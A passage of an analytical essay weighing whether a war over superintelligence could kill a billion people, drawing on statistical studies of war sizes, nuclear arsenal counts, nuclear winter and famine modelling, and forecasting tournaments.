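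Spagat and colleagues used a newer dataset, Project Mars, which lists 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, whether or not the fighters were states. They found that wars broke out much less often after 1950, and that the evidence for a decline remained strong when they looked only at larger wars. They think the superpowers learned from the Korean War how dangerous it was to overturn the existing order by force, and also took from it the idea of a limited war. Three earlier studies had also found signs of a turning point in 1950. A statistician at the University of Oslo who reanalysed Clauset's data also reached conclusions that partly differed from Clauset's.

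Spagat and colleagues make the strongest case for a decline, but it covers only conventional wars and counts only soldiers who died in battle. Military medicine now saves many wounded soldiers who would once have died, so battle deaths can fall even if the fighting is just as fierce. Spagat and colleagues answer that saving lives is part of the decline. They add that disease used to kill far more soldiers than the enemy did, and that counting those deaths would make the decline larger.

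Recent years have been less peaceful. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946, and about 160,000 deaths from organised violence of all kinds. At that rate, a billion deaths would take more than 6,000 years. A gigadeath war would have to come from the extreme end of the distribution of war sizes, which is hard to see in annual totals.

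The debate about whether war is declining matters less to the gigadeath claim than it seems. If wars start half as often, the chance of an enormous one also halves, but the lower frequency doesn't limit how large a war can grow once it starts.

### How wars become large

A war can reach a high death toll by starting violently, lasting a long time or escalating. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compared these explanations using yearly battle deaths in wars from 1946 to 2008. A war's length explained little of its death toll. Ethiopia's civil war with the Oromo Liberation Front had lasted 25 years by 2008 and killed about 650 people, while the last four years of the Chinese civil war killed more than a million.

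They divided each year's deaths by the previous year's to get an escalation factor. If a war kills 10,000 people in its first year and the next two factors are both 3, it kills 30,000 in the second year and 90,000 in the third, for a total of 130,000. In 44% of cases the factor was 1, though this is partly because the data often spread a war's total evenly over several years. In the other cases, the fighting was about as likely to become ten or even a hundred times deadlier the next year as to become less deadly by the same factor. Their model could reproduce the sizes of real wars only if it included such jumps.

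Civil wars tended to subside once they had become very large, whereas wars between states remained at risk of escalating further. De Garis's conflict between citizens would therefore be less likely to reach a billion deaths than a war between the United States and China, unless it drew in governments on both sides. But the evidence about interstate wars is thin, since only 18 of those in the yearly data lasted more than a year. The Taiping Rebellion, which falls outside the period the data cover, also shows that a civil war can kill tens of millions of people, mostly through hunger and disease rather than battle.

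### From the fitted tail to a probability

Clauset's power law makes it possible to estimate the chance of a war with a billion battle deaths. About 54% of the wars in his data had at least 7,061 battle deaths. Of those, the share expected to reach a billion is

(1,000,000,000 ÷ 7,061)^−0.53 ≈ 0.19%

Multiplying the two gives about 0.1%, or one war in a thousand. A new war between states began every 1.91 years on average, so the world could expect 33 or 34 between 2026 and 2090. The chance that at least one of them would cause a billion battle deaths is about 3.3%.

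In his own forecast, which the magazine Nautilus reported in 2018, Clauset estimated a median wait of 1,339 years for such a war, with a 5% chance that it would come within 400 years and a 95% chance within 11,000. This implies a risk before 2090 well below 5%, and probably below the 3.3% from the simpler calculation.

Small changes in the assumptions have a large effect.

| Assumption | Chance of such a war by 2090 |
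|---|---|
| α is 1.53 | 3.3% |
| α is 1.46 | 7.4% |
| α is 1.60 | 1.4% |
| Wars start half as often | 1.7% |
| A billion deaths including civilians, in the same ratio to battle deaths as in the Second World War | 7% |
| Beyond the size of the Second World War, each doubling halves the probability | 0.5% |

The two alternative values of α are within the normal margin of error for Clauset's estimate. The last row is harder to assess, because no war has been larger than the Second World War, so the data can't show whether the tail becomes steeper beyond that size. Other curves besides power laws also fit the known wars, and some of them imply that extreme wars are much rarer.

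The formula also predicts impossible wars. About a third of the wars it expects to cause at least a billion battle deaths would cause more than 8.3 billion, the number of people alive. Braumoeller's similar calculation gave any new war about a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing 8 billion battle deaths. Long before a war killed that many people, nobody would be left to command an army. Above some death toll, wars must therefore be less likely than the formula predicts, but past wars don't show whether that point is 100 million deaths or 5 billion.

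Clauset told Nautilus that nobody should treat the billion-death calculation as a prediction. He used it to test whether wars could have followed the same statistical pattern throughout human history. He thinks they could not have, because the expected wait for a billion-death war is short enough that one should probably have happened already. But no war could have killed a billion people before about 1800, when the world's population reached that number, so the argument works better for smaller catastrophes that earlier populations could have suffered.

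The table gives the chance that at least one of the wars expected by 2090 would grow that large, but the last link in the chain assumes that a major war has already begun. Under the same power law, a war that had already caused as many battle deaths as the Second World War would have about an 11% chance of reaching a billion. This is far below the near-certainty that de Garis draws from his graph, and the estimate has the same weaknesses as the others. But the record of past wars doesn't rule out a billion deaths, and a war several times deadlier than the Second World War would fit the record well. Whether a war could reach a billion depends on what modern weapons can do, which a list of past wars can't show.

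## Could such a war physically kill a billion people?

A major war over AI could kill a billion people if it became a nuclear war in which many cities burned. Blast, heat and radiation would probably kill tens or hundreds of millions, so most of the billion deaths would have to come from hunger, much of it in countries that took no part in the fighting.

### Today's arsenals and direct deaths

The nine nuclear-armed states had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, some 130 more than a year earlier. In a similar count for the Federation of American Scientists, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 2,100 are ready for use at short notice, all of them American, Russian,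 British or French.

The United States and Russia own roughly 83% of the total, according to TRT World's *Nuclear warhead deployments on the rise*. China has far fewer warheads. *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2026) cites American estimates that China had more than 600 by mid-2024 and could have over 1,000 by 2030. Kristensen (2026) thinks China keeps most of them in storage, with perhaps 34 on missiles in January 2026, though he calls that figure very uncertain.

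The most detailed estimate for a war between the United States and China covers only an American attack on China's three new fields of missile silos. In *Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks*, Philippe and Stepanov (2023) simulated two 300-kiloton warheads exploding at each of 270 silos and calculated where the fallout would land using the actual winds from each day of 2021. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons. On average, the simulated attack killed 4.6 million people if the population took shelter and 18 million if it didn't. Most of the deaths came from strikes on one field, which is about 700 kilometres west of Beijing and often upwind of it. The estimate excludes cancers that develop later and any deaths that Chinese retaliation might cause.

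Attacks on cities would kill many more people with fewer weapons. A hundred warheads on China's largest cities would probably kill more than 30 million people at once. Princeton researchers simulated a war between the United States and Russia that killed 34.1 million people and injured 57.4 million, not counting fallout, according to the Washington Examiner's *Doomsday scenario*.

| Attack | Estimated direct deaths |
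|---|---|
| American strike on China's new silo fields, with people sheltering | 4.6 million on average, 14 million on the worst day |
| War between the United States and Russia (Princeton) | 34 million, before fallout |
| Full attack under the American war plan of 1961, including deaths in China | 212 million |
| 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons on cities in seven countries | 360 million |

The 1961 figure comes from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who expected half of the Soviet population to die, according to a report described by the National Security Archive. The last row is the largest war in a study of famine by the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues (2022), with about 82,000 deaths per warhead. At that rate, killing a billion people directly would take about 12,200 warheads, which is every warhead in the world, including those awaiting dismantlement. The real number would be higher,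 because attackers would run out of large cities and each further warhead would kill fewer people.

### From burning cities to famine

Nuclear winter is the global cooling and crop failure that could follow if soot from burning cities blocked enough sunlight. The heat of a nuclear explosion can ignite materials kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires in the wreckage. With enough fuel and little wind, these fires may merge into a firestorm, which draws in air from all sides and sends the smoke up in a single column.

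A nuclear strike doesn't always start a firestorm. Hiroshima burned in one, but the fire in Nagasaki covered only about a quarter as much area, possibly because hills shielded some districts and there was less to burn. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, uses the two cities to show how much the fire depends on the target.

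How long soot stays in the air depends on how high it rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain washes most of it out in about a week. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 7 kilometres up at the poles and 20 at the equator, has almost no rain, so soot there can last for years and spread around the world. The smoke column from the Hamburg firestorm of 1943 reached an estimated 9 to 12 kilometres. Soot can also climb further by itself, because it absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it. Smoke from the Australian wildfires rose from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March 2020.

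Soot at that height would dim sunlight, which would cool the land and reduce rainfall. Xia and colleagues simulated six amounts of soot with a climate model and fed the results into models of crops and fisheries. With 5 million tonnes of soot, the average temperature over farmland fell by up to 1.5°C and harvests fell by 7%, a larger drop in harvests than any since records began in 1961. With 150 million tonnes, farmland cooled by up to 14.8°C and harvests fell by about 90% within three or four years. Fish could not make up for the lost crops, since the wild sea catch supplies only about 0.5% of the world's calories.

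| Warheads exploding over cities | Soot in the stratosphere | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 million tonnes | 52 million | 926 million |
| 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 million tonnes | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 million tonnes | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
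| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five rows cover wars between India and Pakistan, and the last covers a war involving the United States, its allies, Russia and China. The study's headline estimates of more than 2 billion and more than 5 billion deaths come from these figures. India and Pakistan together have fewer than 400 warheads today, so they could not fight a war as large as the one in the fifth row.

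To estimate the number of deaths from the size of harvests, Xia and colleagues assumed that people would eat all stored food in the first year, that countries would stop trading food, and that half of the grain farmers now feed to animals would go to people instead. Each country would then give 1,911 calories a day, enough to survive, to as many people as possible and nothing to everyone else. The last column shows how many people would get nothing, out of a 2010 population of 6.7 billion.

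Xia and colleagues left out hardier crops, greenhouses and new kinds of food, all of which would save lives, so their toll is too high in that respect. They also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser and assumed more efficient food rationing than any real government would manage, which makes the toll too low.

Soot would also damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light, but this would add little to the death toll. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that a war producing 5 million tonnes of soot would cause up to 75,000 extra skin cancer deaths over a century.

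### Would enough soot rise?

The strongest challenge to these numbers comes from *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), by Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first nuclear weapons. They studied the smallest war in the table, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, but Reisner and colleagues simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke.

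Their fire produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, close to the usual 5 million, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain could remove it. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. When they started the climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot in the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere, the simulated world cooled about as much as earlier studies had predicted. So the two groups largely agree about how soot at that height affects the climate, but disagree about how much would get there.

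Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University and one of Xia's co-authors, objected with several colleagues that the Los Alamos team had simulated an area with too little to burn and too much wind. They said the team had also stopped the simulation too early and ignored the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud. That heat can lift a smoke column by several kilometres.

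In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), Reisner and colleagues ran further simulations with different amounts of fuel and defended their choice of wind speed and run length. They agreed that the effect of condensation needed more research. This is a large concession, because condensation could determine whether the soot reaches the stratosphere. They also agreed that their simulated fire had not become a firestorm, but argued that firestorms are unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete.

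Wagman and colleagues (2020), at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, then varied the amount of fuel in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. They found no effect on the average global climate if each square metre of city burned 10 kilograms of fuel. At 160 kilograms, with a hundred such fires burning at once, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The effect on sunlight lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies.

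Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to find severe cooling, while those at weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. He thinks the laboratories have an interest in keeping nuclear first strikes credible. That possible bias is a reason to want independent checks, but Los Alamos has not made its data and code easily available. Livermore, also a weapons laboratory, doesn't fit the pattern neatly, because it found that burning cities with enough fuel could cool the Earth.

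The National Academies committee did not settle the dispute. It did no modelling of its own and gave no death toll. It found that the largest physical uncertainties concern the fires and their smoke, and that these carry over into every later step. It criticised earlier studies for assuming that countries would fire their whole arsenals, and considered it more likely that they would fire about half. The committee proposed that future studies use four standard scenarios, with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads, and that several teams run the same scenarios through different models.

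The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a newer study that simulated a regional war with a British climate model. In the simulation, the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1°C in the first year, with drops of around 5°C in Russia and 4°C in the United States, and the effects lasted about six years. This supports the claim that soot would cool the climate, but a global climate model is too coarse to simulate a burning city, so it can't show how much soot would rise. A United Nations scientific panel will report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

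### Which assumptions move the toll past a billion?

On Xia and colleagues' assumptions about food, famine would kill a billion people once about 17 or 18 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere. The amount is a product of five things:

soot = number of fires × area of each × fuel burned per square metre × share that becomes soot × share that rises high enough

Suppose that 250 warheads each burn 60 square kilometres of city and 2% of the fuel becomes soot. If each square metre holds 100 kilograms of fuel that burns and 80% of the soot reaches the stratosphere, 24 million tonnes of soot end up there. With half as much fuel and only 50% of the soot rising that far, the total is 7.5 million tonnes. Interpolating from the table, the first war would starve about 1.3 billion people and the second about 400 million. These inputs are invented, but the real uncertainty is at least as wide.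 *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn 2026) reports that estimates of how well modern cities would burn range from so low that nuclear winter would be impossible to so high that it would be certain.

The choice of targets matters just as much, because there is little to burn around silos in a desert. The United States and China have enough warheads to set fire to 250 cities or districts, but an exchange confined to silos, submarines and air bases would produce much less soot, even if its fallout killed millions.

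How countries respond to the famine could matter more than either. In the simulation with 47 million tonnes of soot, 2.5 billion people would go without food if countries stopped trading. The same harvest could feed everyone if countries shared it equally, households wasted nothing and all animal feed went to people. With 150 million tonnes, sharing would not be enough, because the remaining food could keep only about three people in ten alive, by the same study's figures.

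New foods might save many of the rest. Jehn cites research finding that continued trade, food aid and rapid adaptation could prevent most and perhaps all of the famine deaths. People could move crops to warmer places, build simple greenhouses, farm seaweed and grow protein from microbes in tanks. Jehn wrote the review with help from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which promotes such foods. He doesn't claim that governments would cooperate. During the rice crisis of 2007–08, a much smaller shock, several exporters banned sales abroad to protect their own people.

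A billion deaths might be possible even without much cooling. A war that destroyed factories, ports and power stations in the largest economies would cut off fertiliser, pesticides and fuel for farmers elsewhere. Jehn cites an estimate that losing them could reduce harvests by up to 70%, although part of that overlaps with losses from the climate. The world stores only about nine months of food. Researchers have studied this route much less than nuclear winter, so nobody can confidently estimate how many people it would kill.

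### Diseases and weapons that do not exist yet

Disease could in principle kill on the same scale. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed roughly 50 million people, and the Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's population. The Soviet Union secretly prepared smallpox and plague as weapons. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to their strongest models because they could not rule out that the models would help people make biological weapons.

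It is conjecture that a state could design a disease that kills a billion people, and that it would release one in a war. A contagious disease would probably spread back to the attacker, so a sensible government would want a vaccine first and would have to give it to its own people without anyone noticing. Leaders who expected to lose everything might release the disease without waiting for a vaccine.

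The weapons that AI might invent are more speculative. De Garis didn't specify the late 21st-century weapons he was counting on, beyond ideas such as the plague of microscopic machines. Without them, his claim depends on nuclear weapons, whose number has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. A major war could then end without any nuclear explosion, or with explosions that burned few cities. A billion deaths would be one possible outcome of a major war, whereas de Garis treated it as the normal one.

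If the higher estimates of soot and famine are right, governments have been able to kill billions of people since the Cold War. A war over AI could then kill that many without the future weapons the claim assumes, and could do so before late in the century.

### From data centres to cities

A limited exchange of strikes on data centres would kill far fewer than a billion people. Few people work in these buildings, and conventional missile strikes on several dozen of them would probably kill hundreds or thousands. Strikes on power stations would endanger more people, especially if hospitals and water pumps lost electricity for weeks.

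For such an exchange to end in burning cities, the victim would first have to retaliate against something more valuable than data centres, such as military bases or ships. Then one side would have to believe it was about to lose its nuclear forces, its government or a war it had to win. One side would have to use a nuclear weapon, and the other would have to respond with one of its own. Finally, the targets would have to shift from military forces to cities, or include so many bases and ports near cities that the result would be much the same. Leaders could stop at any of these points if they could still communicate and had a way to back down without humiliation.

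War games about Taiwan suggest how the middle steps might happen. Three of the 15 games in one American series ended in what the report, reproduced by the Republic of Agora (2024), calls a nuclear holocaust. The danger was greatest when China's invasion was failing and defeat threatened the Communist Party's rule, because Chinese leaders might then gamble on nuclear weapons to rescue the campaign. American diplomacy that offered them a way out did more to prevent this than nuclear threats. A government that thought it was about to lose both a war and the race to superintelligence would be under similar pressure.

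Hu and colleagues reached a much lower figure by asking experts for probabilities in two workshops. They put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China by 2030 at 1.3%, rising to only 2% if China took control of Taiwan by force. These estimates seem hard to reconcile with three disasters in 15 games, although games designed to study nuclear use will naturally produce more of it.

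The structure of the forecast also keeps the number low. In their model, a crisis makes nuclear use more likely only by making the United States more likely to station nuclear weapons in the region. The chance of an exchange is 3.4% with such weapons there and 1.1% without them, and a Chinese takeover of Taiwan gives a 38% chance that they are sent:

0.38 × 3.4% + 0.62 × 1.1% ≈ 2.0%

If the United States sent no nuclear weapons, the estimate would be 1.1% even while the two countries were fighting over Taiwan. Both would still have submarines and long-range missiles, so the 2% is probably too low for a war that has already begun. It is even less informative about a war that began with attacks on AI laboratories, a scenario the experts did not consider.

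### What forecasters expect

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, is the best-known attempt to estimate the likelihood of disasters this large. Its participants were 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about world events, and 80 experts, many of them specialists in a particular danger. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. That would be about 830 million people today and about a billion late in the century. In 2024 the institute asked a different group about nuclear war, using a threshold of 10 million deaths.

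| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Any catastrophe by 2100 | 9% | 20% |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | 4% | 8% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered disease by 2100 | 0.8% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045 | 1% | 5% |

The figures are medians, and the experts' figure for each danger comes from specialists in that danger. The two groups argued for months, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, but hardly changed each other's minds. The gap was smallest for nuclear war, where the experts' figure was twice the superforecasters', and largest for AI, where the experts' figure was about six times as high.

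Neither group's record can settle the matter, because nobody has forecast an event like this and seen it happen. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two. Experts know more about the danger, but people who already fear it are more likely to make a career of studying it. Both groups also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it about 9%, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

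The nuclear answers are also hard to reconcile. If the yearly risk implied by the superforecasters' 1% by 2045 stayed constant, the chance of a war with 10 million nuclear deaths by 2100 would be about 3.6%. Yet the earlier superforecasters gave 4% for a nuclear war that kills more than 10% of humanity, which should be much rarer. Extended the same way, the experts' 5% becomes about 17% by 2100, compared with their 8% for the larger disaster, so they seem to think that about half of such wars would kill at least a tenth of humanity. A mismatch is not surprising, because different people answered the two surveys in different years, and the first took place months after Russia invaded Ukraine. But it is a reason not to make much of the difference between 4% and 8%.

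None of these questions was about a war over AI. The nuclear figures cover wars that start for any reason, including a conflict over Taiwan, Ukraine or Kashmir, or a false alarm, so a war over superintelligence would account for only part of each figure. The forecasters answered before American researchers began to discuss publicly when the United States might attack a Chinese AI project, so they may have given such a war too little weight.
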